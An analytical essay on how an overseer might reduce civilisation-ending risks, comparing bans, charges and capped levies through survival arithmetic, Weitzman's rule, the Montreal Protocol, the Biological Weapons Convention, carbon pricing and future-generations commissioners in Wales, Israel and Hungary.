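Suppose a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends it. Its chance of lasting $t$ years is $0.999^t$, which falls to 37% after a thousand years and to about one in 22,000 after ten thousand.

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
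| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Cutting a constant risk tenfold makes the average wait ten times longer, 10,000 years instead of 1,000, but the catastrophe still comes eventually. A risk that halves every century soon becomes so small that the civilisation will probably never suffer the catastrophe at all. If $h(t)$ is the yearly risk at time $t$, the chance of surviving for ever is

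$$\exp\left(-\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt\right).$$

For the halving risk, the integral is $0.001 \times 100/\ln 2$, or 0.144, which gives an 87% chance. Any constant risk makes the integral infinite and the chance zero.

The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were half its original level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, the civilisation would have a 63% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 40% chance of lasting a million. Its chance of lasting for ever would still be zero, because the risks add up to infinity.

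The same arithmetic applies to an imperfect ban. Suppose a ban permanently removes 99% of the original 0.1% annual risk, while a tax removes only half of it but pays for defences that halve the remainder every century. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 99% with the ban and 93% with the tax. The two chances become equal after about 7,200 years. By 100,000 years, the chance is 37% with the ban and still 93% with the tax. Combining the ban with the improving defences would give a 99.9% chance of surviving for ever.

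A brief effort can therefore have a permanent benefit if the risk is falling anyway. Halving the risk for the first century alone would raise the chance of surviving for ever from 87% to 90%. If the risk were constant, the same effort would raise the chance of reaching any later date by about a twentieth, but the chance of surviving for ever would stay at zero.

Nobody knows the real yearly risk, and this uncertainty makes the long-run odds of survival better than they would be if the average risk were certain. Suppose yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Averaging the survival chances under each gives about an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is low. Using the average risk of 0.055% instead would wrongly give 0.4%.

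If the civilisation can recover from a disaster, a constant risk is much less alarming. At 0.1% a year, it should expect about ten disasters in 10,000 years, and an overseer can weigh the damage they would do against the cost of preventing them, as governments do with floods. But the overseer must also account for the chance that a disaster leads to something worse. If one disaster in twenty ended in permanent collapse, the yearly risk of collapse would be 0.005%, and the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years would be about 61%.

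### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a price and a limit

An overseer that can accept some remaining risk still has to choose between a charge and a limit. If it knows exactly what people gain from an activity, it can get the same result with either. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the overseer doesn't know this.

Suppose a government wants a factory to remove ten tonnes of a pollutant from its smoke each year. It can order the factory to do so, or it can pay a price per tonne at which it expects the factory to choose ten. It has to decide before it knows the cost. Removing another tonne is equally likely to cost 2 units more or 2 units less than the government estimated.

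The order makes the factory remove ten tonnes whatever the cost, while the price lets it remove more when the work is cheap and less when it is expensive. The size of the adjustment depends on the slope of marginal cost, $C''$, or how much more each extra tonne costs than the one before. If $C''$ is 2, a shock of 2 changes the factory's choice by one tonne, so it removes either eleven tonnes or nine. This flexibility lowers costs by 1 unit on average.

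The public, however, loses more from the missing tonne than it gains from the extra one. The difference depends on the slope of marginal benefit, $B''$, which is negative because each further tonne removed does less good. If $B''$ is −1, the variation reduces the public's benefit by 0.5 units on average, and the price does better than the order by 0.5. If $B''$ is −10, the average loss is 5 units, and the order does better by 4.

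With $s$ for the variance of the cost shocks, here 4, the advantage of the price is approximately

$$\frac{s\,(B''+C'')}{2C''^2}.$$

A price does better than a limit when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and worse when it is flatter. Uncertainty about the benefits affects this comparison only if it is correlated with uncertainty about the costs.

The marginal benefit curve is steepest near a threshold for disaster, where a slight shortfall does great harm. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an enemy's attack. He also imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offered a price per flight, the airlines with the lowest costs would do the work, but too few planes might turn up. Ordering each airline to send some would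 waste money but be much safer.

A limit also does better when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price then greatly changes the result. If $C''$ were 0.5 in the factory example, a shock of 2 would change the amount removed by four tonnes, and the order would do better by 4 even with $B''$ at −1. Weitzman concluded that a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more situations than a badly chosen limit can, so cautious planners will often prefer limits.

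Prices do better when many independent producers share the work. Suppose ten small factories replace the large one, with the same total capacity, and their costs vary independently. Even with $B''$ at −10, the price now has an advantage of 0.5, because most of the variation cancels out and the cheapest factories do the most work. Having many producers helps only if the harm depends on the total. If one escaped virus could kill everyone, care at nine laboratories can't offset carelessness at a tenth.

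The case for limits over charges is stronger when safety requires the greatest sacrifice just when it is most needed. In an arms race, for instance, a country that slows down for safety may lose its lead, but a rushed project is more likely to go wrong. A government facing only a charge would tend to pay it and keep rushing.

Countries may also choose the wrong tool because each considers only its own losses. Weitzman (2019), in *prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, showed that when several jurisdictions act strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits. If each of ten countries bears a tenth of the harm, $B''$ is −1 for each country but −10 for the world. With the other numbers unchanged, every country would choose a price, even though limits would be better for the world.

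The formula is an approximation for modest uncertainty. It assumes that the factory obeys the order and that the government cannot change its decision for a while. A government that could revise its price or limit instantly would do equally well with either, so the rule matters most for dangers that develop faster than an overseer can respond.

### A charge with a limit behind it

A government can use a price and a limit together. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed issuing tradable licences for a fixed total of pollution. The government would pay firms for unused licences, so they would keep cutting pollution if that turned out to be cheap. It would also charge them a penalty for pollution beyond their licences, so they could exceed the total if cutting turned out to be extremely expensive.

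That last provision is sensible for ordinary pollution, where bankrupting an industry may be worse than allowing some extra smoke, but it is dangerous when the extra amount could cause a catastrophe. An overseer worried about catastrophe would instead use a charge for ordinary cases and a fixed cap for extreme ones.

In the virus example, a charge of 6 for every hundred experiments above the limit keeps most countries to two hundred a year, but a country that values its experiments unusually highly runs seven hundred. If the authority also forbids anyone to run more than four hundred, that country runs four hundred and pays 12. The extra two hundred experiments are worth 28 to it, a gain that a strict limit of two hundred would have prevented. The cap should be well below the point of real danger, to allow for cheating. If inspectors may miss a hundred experiments and laboratories become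 unsafe at five hundred, the cap should be no higher than four hundred.

Another method is to raise the price as the amount grows. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) recommends charging a firm more for each further unit of pollution than for the last. The best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less certain about the industry's overall costs, and flatter when it can see that firms differ. A rich or reckless participant can still pay to exceed any level, so a rising charge can't replace the cap.

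### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful global ban is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In November 2026 the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic.

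The ban has not been fully obeyed. Countries had reported that by 2010 they had stopped making CFCs for uses that release them into the air. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the American atmospheric agency NOAA, announced that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had risen. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year higher than the average for 2002–2012, a rise of 25%. Investigators traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

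The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* recounts. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, to 52,000 tonnes. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the treaty's first known substantive violation, and quoted Montzka's view that the treaty "appears to have passed" a major test. The 2022 assessment, however, found that large gaps in monitoring made it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

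*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, a study of one of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, dates the unexpected CFC-11 emissions to between 2012 and 2017. The cheating lasted about six years before anyone announced it. That delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up gradually and reverses once the chemicals leave the air. The emissions were also unusually easy to detect, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and a monitoring station can pick it up far from the factory.

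The ban also has legal gaps. Companies may still use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. The emissions will delay the ozone layer's full recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). Carbon tetrachloride also still escapes, although countries were supposed to stop releasing it by 2010. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* measured about 7,600 tonnes a year there.

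Enforcement has improved for some chemicals. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the fall in emissions of another CFC as evidence of a successful phase-out. But at their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. They also discussed a continuing gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The 2022 assessment had found these emissions to be as much as eight times higher than expected.

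### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian drugs and vaccines, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

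In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, about seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

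Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread. A similar accident with a contagious weapon might have killed people around the world while the treaty was in force.

The convention may still have reduced the danger. Most of its members have never been caught with biological weapons, and a legal ban makes it harder for a government to recruit scientists openly. But many members might have gone without such weapons anyway. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, and already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So it is hard to say how much of the restraint the convention caused.

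A treaty with inspectors would probably have done better, though not as well as the Montreal Protocol. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines, and unless something goes wrong, it releases nothing that a distant monitoring station could detect. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

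### What carbon prices have achieved

Governments have tried soft constraints most widely on carbon dioxide. More than seventy schemes put a price on emissions, either through a tax or by making companies buy permits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 schemes and found that introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by an average of 10.4% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the figure to 6.8%.

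Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, argue that the evidence is weaker than that. The original analysis found significant reductions in 17 schemes. When Piseddu and colleagues kept only estimates that were both well designed and precise enough to detect the effect expected for each scheme, only nine schemes, eight in China and one in the north-eastern United States, still showed a reduction. They blame low prices. At the median price of $12 a tonne, any effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. They add that, for the same reason, no one can conclude that carbon prices don't work.

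The nine schemes are also poor guides to what would happen elsewhere. China's pilot schemes cut emissions by an estimated 13.1% at prices below $8, while the European Union's cut them by 7.3% at $20. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think this is partly because China had cheaper ways to reduce emissions. The American scheme began at about the same time as a shale gas boom, which made it cheap for power stations to stop burning coal. Emissions there fell by an estimated 21%, although the carbon price averaged only $3.

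Some of the apparent reductions may be emissions that moved elsewhere. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, report that economic models generally predict this, because factories outside a scheme can produce more when those inside it cut back. But studies that follow a scheme for longer tend to find larger reductions, perhaps because companies need time to replace their equipment.

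Higher prices would presumably do more. Reviews of fuel markets find that a 1% rise in the price of a fuel eventually cuts its use by 0.31% to 0.85%. If those rates held for larger changes, doubling the price would cut use by between 19% and 45%, so more than half would remain. That would be valuable for the climate but inadequate for a hazard that could end civilisation. Reducing a constant fatal risk by 10% lengthens the average wait before the catastrophe from, say, 1,000 years to only 1,111.

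Policies other than pricing can also have modest effects. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review of 187 studies of many kinds of policy, puts the median effect at about 5% a year compared with no policy, though effects vary widely.

### Why the records are hard to compare

The ban removed 99.5% of its target and the prices about a tenth of theirs, but this gap alone doesn't show that bans work much better than prices, because CFCs were easier to replace than the sources of carbon dioxide. A manufacturer could replace the CFC in a refrigerator with a different chemical and sell much the same refrigerator. Carbon dioxide comes from most of the ways people produce heat, electricity and movement, and for a long time the alternatives cost far more.

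Cheap substitutes would have helped a tax on CFCs too. If replacing a tonne of a chemical costs every company about $1,000, a tax of $900 changes almost nothing and a tax of $1,100 eliminates nearly all of it. This is Weitzman's case of flat marginal cost, in which a limit is safer because the regulator doesn't have to guess the replacement cost. A high enough tax, though, would give almost the same result as a limit.

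According to the 2022 assessment, the treaty's controls also encouraged companies to develop replacement chemicals, so the cheap substitutes did not arise independently of the treaty. Some of these replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase them down too. Subsidies can likewise make a later ban easier by encouraging substitutes. Solar power, for example, makes a future ban on coal much less expensive than it would have been in 2000.

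The Montreal Protocol combined a ban with financial incentives. Richer countries pay poorer ones to comply, through a fund with an agreed budget of $695 million for 2027–2029. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990 while it was phasing them out. Most governments that adopted carbon pricing also subsidised clean energy or regulated power stations.

The Soviet case suggests that the value of cheating matters as much as the type of rule. The Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons in the hope of gaining an advantage in a war for survival, whereas a company that illegally made CFC-11 saved some money on foam.

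### Which tool suits which hazard

A charge suits slow, repairable harm from many sources, as in Bostrom's example of greenhouse gases. But if warming approached a point where ice sheets would collapse irreversibly, each further cut in emissions would bring much more benefit, and governments would have reason to add a fixed cap on total emissions.

| Hazard | How it behaves | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
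| One year's carbon emissions | Many sources; harm builds up slowly | A charge that rises over time |
| Total emissions near a tipping point | Small excess may do great harm | A charge, with a cap on the total |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Slow, reversible harm; cheap substitutes | A ban, with help for poorer countries |
| Work on highly lethal, contagious viruses | One accident may be irreversible | A ban, with defences that keep improving |

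For some of the slow changes that worry Bostrom, a tax should be combined with a fixed limit. A tax could slow the rate at which uploads give up conscious activities, but the change might become irreversible once the uploads that kept those activities were few and poor. Guaranteeing them a minimum share of resources would guard against this, much as a cap limits pollution. The lowest share from which they could recover would be a guess, so the minimum should be set well above it.

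The hardest cases are those in which one breach could be fatal. An overseer that wants a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years can accept an average yearly risk of about 0.001% from all causes. Suppose its ban on some technology is seriously breached once every forty years, roughly the record of the Montreal Protocol so far. Even if there were no other dangers, each breach would need to have less than a one in 2,400 chance of ending civilisation.

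Illegal foam-making easily meets that standard. A secret laboratory working on a virus designed to kill as many people as possible may not, and nobody could measure the risk well enough to be sure. A ban on such hazards is worth having even if some people evade it, but inspectors can't reduce the risk enough by themselves. Filtered air and faster vaccines would make a breach less likely to be fatal, though they wouldn't stop anyone from cheating, and they can keep improving after inspectors have found everyone they are likely to find.

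## Whether a body that cannot forbid has any influence

An authority has to collect a charge or enforce a cap, and the public offices that represent future generations can usually do neither. Most can only advise, review or delay, so they have far less power than a world authority that could tax whole ways of life. But they are the closest existing examples of an oversight body, and their records are some of the best evidence of what one could achieve without the power to forbid.

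Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, explain why people concerned with the long run might want to change institutions. States have far more money and power than private donors, and their institutions tend to last, so changing how a state makes decisions may influence many later choices. One reform they mention is appointing more ombudspeople for the future, officials who look after the interests of people not yet born. Such an official can be useful even if nobody knows which danger will come next.

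### What the Welsh Commissioner can require

The best-documented office is in Wales. According to Law Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, passed the Act on 17 March 2015. The Act covers ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies, including the National Library.

Each of these bodies must set itself objectives and contribute as much as it can to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one. It must also try to meet present needs without compromising the needs of future generations. To do this, it has to consider the long term, prevent problems, involve the people affected, work with other bodies and check how its objectives affect one another. These are mostly rules about how to decide, so a council that considers the long-term effects of a car park and then builds it anyway has probably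 obeyed them.

The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how well a public body takes account of the long term, require relevant information from it, and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it itself judges that it has a good reason not to, or decides to tackle the problem another way. It must publish its response and explain any refusal.

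Refusing a recommendation means explaining the refusal in public, which can be embarrassing. The Commissioner can't control how embarrassing it is, because that depends on whether voters, journalists and opposition politicians read the explanation and care about it.

Derek Walker, the present Commissioner, told a Senedd inquiry that his strongest power, conducting a review, was not a strong one. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the inquiry report by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee, describes three kinds of Welsh commissioner. Regulators enforce legal standards, champions defend the rights of a particular group, and promoters encourage and advise. Walker is a promoter, which he called the weakest kind. For example, he has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, but he can't order one.

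By March 2026 the office had used its review power only twice, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, and it lists another review, Project Ynni, for 2026. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, so the number of reviews understates the power's effect. But the threat is weaker if public bodies know that the Commissioner may be unable to afford a review. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules has stopped him from saving up for them. His budget is about £1.6 million a year, or £1 for every £19,000 that the Welsh public sector spends, and it comes from the Welsh Government, which is one of the bodies he reviews.

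### The M4 relief road

In June 2019 the First Minister of Wales, Mark Drakeford, rejected a £1.4 billion motorway that would have relieved congestion on the M4 around Newport, although an inspector had supported it after a public inquiry. Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019), had objected that the road was a short-term, "20th century solution" that didn't fit the Well-being of Future Generations Act. She called Drakeford's decision brave.

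It is hard to know how much she influenced the decision. Drakeford's cabinet had already decided in April not to pay for the road. The decision letter, quoted by Highways Magazine, mentions the cost, other demands on the budget and uncertainty about the government's finances. BBC News (2019) also pointed to a change of leader. Drakeford had always been less keen on the road than his predecessor, Carwyn Jones, whose party had promised it in its 2016 manifesto.

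Drakeford said he would have refused the road on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes him as giving "very significant weight" to the harm to protected wildlife sites on the Gwent Levels. The Commissioner may have made that reason easier to give and to defend against an inspector who had weighed the matter differently. But the sites had legal protection long before the Act, and a leader who disliked the road and couldn't afford it would probably have cancelled it without the Commissioner.

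The argument has since reopened. Plaid Cymru formed a new government after the May 2026 election and ruled out the original route, but said it would consider other road options. On 6 October Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). That afternoon they announced an 18-month study of road improvements to reduce congestion on the M4. Two weeks later Labour, which had cancelled the relief road when in power, was calling the government's plans inadequate and asking for a relief road (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*).

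Whatever influence Howe had in 2019, it delayed the choice by seven years and perhaps removed one route. A law against the road might not have lasted any longer, because a new majority could have repealed it.

### What auditors and the Senedd found

The Auditor General for Wales, who checks how public bodies spend their money, concluded in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and some long-term plans but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Audit Wales found that practice varied within and between organisations, and that the health system in particular needed to improve further.

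The Senedd committee reached a similar verdict in March 2026. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in its discussions, and few knew much about the Act. Many felt that public bodies consulted them for show and then ignored them. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's language while working against its aims.

There are some modest successes. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that all thirteen of the local boards that bring public services together are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the Commissioner's 2025 report. Some organisations outside the Act's reach, such as the Football Association of Wales, have taken up its ideas. But several witnesses, including Howe, said it was difficult to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision.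 Councils elsewhere in Britain, which have no such Commissioner, also assess climate risks.

In 2025 Walker recommended that the government set aside a protected and growing sum for preventing problems such as illness. The government refused, arguing that protected funds would stop councils and other bodies from managing their own budgets, and that it was hard to separate prevention from other spending. These are respectable reasons, and publishing them did the government very little harm.

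Howe's review of the Welsh Government found that the Act's success depended more on leadership and commitment than on established procedures. The Act's effects are therefore fragile, because committed leaders retire or lose elections.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the Commissioner should have stronger powers. Several health and environmental bodies feared that penalties would replace cooperation with box-ticking. They had an interest in saying so, because they would face the penalties. But the Auditor General and Howe also broadly favoured encouragement, and some councils complained that the Act was too weak. Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* (2026) argues that public bodies need both support and someone to hold them to account.

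The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. In the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), its chair asked for "real teeth". The new power would be fairly weak, and in practice would only let the Commissioner delay decisions, because most of the duties concern how a body decides. A court that found a breach would usually make the body decide again properly, and the body could then reach the same decision.

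### Israel and Hungary

In 2001, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills in most areas of policy other than defence and foreign affairs. The Knesset had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion.

Because time is valuable in a parliament, a power to delay works like a charge that is larger the more of a hurry the government is in. Suppose a month's delay would make a government miss a deadline, and it counts this as a loss of 5 units. It should then accept any amendment that means a loss of less than 5, if that persuades the commissioner to finish early.

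Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the Knesset didn't replace him. It later repealed the law that created his post. Members complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, two researchers who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, cited the case as a warning against giving commissioners too much power.

Hungary's office had stronger legal powers, mainly over environmental matters. The Hungarian parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, and start or join court cases over official decisions that threatened the environment.

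A new constitution took effect in 2012 and replaced Hungary's separate parliamentary commissioners with a single chief ombudsman. The spokesman for future generations became one of the ombudsman's deputies. He could still investigate and publish opinions, but he now had to ask the ombudsman to take a case to the Constitutional Court.

The office has had some influence since its demotion. In 2018 the Constitutional Court blocked a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, partly to protect groundwater for future generations. The deputy ombudsman had warned against loosening the rules, but the country's president brought the case to the court.

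### Whether strong offices provoke their own abolition

These histories suggest that governments abolish offices that can obstruct them and keep weak ones because those change little. Suppose a government expects an office to cause eight delays before the next election, each doing 5 units of political damage, and thinks the bad publicity from abolishing the office would do 30. Abolishing it avoids a net 10 units of damage. If the office could only publish awkward reports that did 1 unit of damage each, eight reports would do less damage than abolishing it, so the government would have reason to keep it.

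On this reasoning, an office can't cause its masters more trouble than abolishing it would. Anything that makes abolition harder, such as a place in the constitution or a popular following, lets it cause more trouble. Even a place in the constitution may not be enough protection, as in Hungary, where the governing party had the two-thirds majority it needed to write a new constitution. The Senedd committee also suggested that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should appoint and pay the Commissioner. That would at least stop ministers from quietly weakening the office by cutting its budget.

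Israel fits the hypothesis well. Hungary fits it less well, because the same reform abolished the separate commissioners for data protection and minority rights, so Fülöp's conduct may have had little to do with it. Wales fits the part about survival, but its Commissioner has not really been tested, because Labour, whose government proposed the Act, led every Welsh government until May 2026. Plaid Cymru has so far shown no sign of wanting to abolish the post.

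Weak offices can disappear too. In 1993 France set up a purely advisory Council for the Rights of Future Generations, led by the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau. He resigned in protest in 1995 when France resumed nuclear testing, and the council stopped meeting. But Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which mainly writes reports, has lasted since 1993.

Three cases would be weak evidence even if they all fitted. If an office's power made no difference to its survival, and each office had an even chance of closing or losing rank, there would be a one-in-eight chance that both strong offices did so while the weak one survived. If the hypothesis were true and predicted each outcome with 80% reliability, the chance would be about half. Someone who gave the hypothesis even odds beforehand should then become about 80% confident in it, or 72% if Hungary doesn't count. Both figures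 are too high, because whoever thought of the hypothesis already knew the outcomes.

### The United Nations and soft law

There is no international commissioner for future generations. Governments turned down a proposal for one, a High Commissioner for Future Generations, during the negotiations for the 2012 Rio conference. On 22 September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take the needs and interests of future people into account. The Secretary-General had proposed a special envoy to support this work, but the declaration only took note of the proposal. The members did agree to review progress at a high-level meeting of the General Assembly, in the session that begins in September 2028.

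The UN declaration is an example of soft law, meaning rules that people agree to but no court will enforce. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) says that law can be soft in three ways: it may not be binding, it may be vague, or it may have no independent party to interpret and apply it. The declaration is soft in all three. The Welsh Act is binding, but many of its duties are vague and its Commissioner can't enforce them.

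Non-binding agreements sometimes work better than treaties. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea pledged, in a non-binding declaration, to halve their discharges of nutrients and certain poisons by 1995. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, a collection edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff (1998), found that such declarations had led to more ambitious action than the binding treaties covering the same sea. Governments are cautious about what they promise in a treaty because they may be held to it. The declaration also set a numerical target and a deadline, and ministers met regularly to compare results. Most countries roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed the one for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms and is harder to control.

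Soft law can also gain force when citizens take it up. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to respect human rights, in a text that no court could enforce. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to publicise violations, and Western governments raised these at later conferences. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this pressure contributed to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. The dissidents knew what their governments had signed, whereas many of the Welsh community groups that might use the Well-being of Future Generations Act in the same way have barely heard of it.

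British listed companies, under a comply-or-explain rule like the Welsh duty, have to follow a code of good management or say why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), followed 245 of these companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave investors standard explanations with very little information. Investors who dislike an explanation can at least sell their shares, whereas people born in 2100 can't do anything about one published today.

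This research suggests that a body without the power to forbid should ask for specific things by specific dates, publish who has done them, and have allies who can put pressure on those who haven't. The Welsh Commissioner's call for protected funding for prevention was specific but still failed, and he needed an ally with some power over the budget.

### How far the comparison goes

All these offices work over years or decades, inside states that can overrule or abolish them. None has tried to influence a civilisation's course over centuries or had to restrain rival powers. Persuading one government is also much easier than persuading all of them, and if several countries could each build a weapon capable of ending civilisation, one government's refusal might be enough to end it.

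None of these offices has faced a threat to civilisation as a whole. The Covid-19 pandemic came closest, and witnesses told the Senedd committee that it had distracted public bodies from their long-term goals.

The pandemic also showed that advice can be powerful. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and businesses largely on the advice of scientists who had no authority to order it. Ministers listened because hospitals were filling up and the forecasts were about the next few weeks. Someone warning about a laboratory accident that might kill everyone but has never happened could not point to full hospitals.

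## Whether the overseer can be trusted, and what freedom it leaves

Governments could overrule or abolish the offices in Wales, Israel and Hungary. A world authority able to tax unwilling countries, or to stop them building a weapon, would be much harder to remove, and people would depend on its judgement and good intentions for as long as it lasted. The power behind taxes may be as great as the power behind bans, even though taxes look gentler. Some writers also think people are freer under fixed rules than under incentives that someone keeps adjusting.

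### Rules that people can plan around

Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, argued that a free government binds itself to rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan their lives around it. He compared such rules to putting up signposts rather than ordering people which road to take. He thought that if officials can foresee exactly how a measure will affect each person, they are choosing the outcome themselves and leaving that person no choice.

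Under Hayek's test, a ban can be acceptable and a tax unacceptable. He accepted building regulations and factory laws, provided they were meant to be permanent and didn't single anyone out. A ban on all virus experiments above a published limit would therefore pass, while a tax that officials reset every month for each laboratory would fail.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came to a similar view in *Free to Optimize* (2009), where he asks how a far more intelligent being could help people without taking over their lives. Suppose an AI aims to ensure that someone has at least $1 million. It predicts that they will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. Although the gift is small, the AI would have made up any shortfall, so the person would have ended up with $1 million however little they did. Another AI gives them $1 million and then leaves them alone.

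| What the person earns | Total if the AI tops it up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times larger than the $250, but the final total still depends on what the person does. Yudkowsky thinks people can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

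A charge can work like the top-up. In the virus example, a country that gets unusually large benefits from its experiments runs seven hundred of them a year at a charge of 6. If the authority insists on two hundred, it can raise that country's charge to 16 and change it again whenever the country's circumstances change. The country then runs two hundred no matter what it wants, as it would under a ban, and it can't even know next year's charge.

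This is awkward for soft steering, because a levy has to change when a ruthless group's advantage changes, or the group will outgrow everyone else. A reasonable compromise is to publish the formula for changing the levy. If the rate rises by half a point whenever the group's share of wealth rises by one percentage point, everyone can plan for the increase. But the group can also evade the increase by hiding wealth or splitting into smaller groups, and the overseer will then be tempted to abandon the formula.

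Kogelmann (2026), in *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law*, questions whether such rules are valuable because they protect people's plans. Markets upset plans too. The car ruined people who had trained to drive horse-drawn buggies, yet Hayek didn't want to restrain the market for their sake. Like John Stuart Mill, Kogelmann would value people's use of their creative powers rather than the success of their plans. That fits Yudkowsky's example well, since the person with the flat gift may still fail, but through their own choices.

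Kogelmann also points out that a law can be public, clear, stable and equal for everyone and still be terrible, such as one that allows officials to torture convicted criminals. An overseer that follows its own rules could do great harm predictably. Hayek later doubted that legislators could make life predictable by writing clear rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, by the 1970s he preferred principles that emerge gradually from judges' decisions. An overseer dealing with a new technology would have few earlier decisions to learn from.

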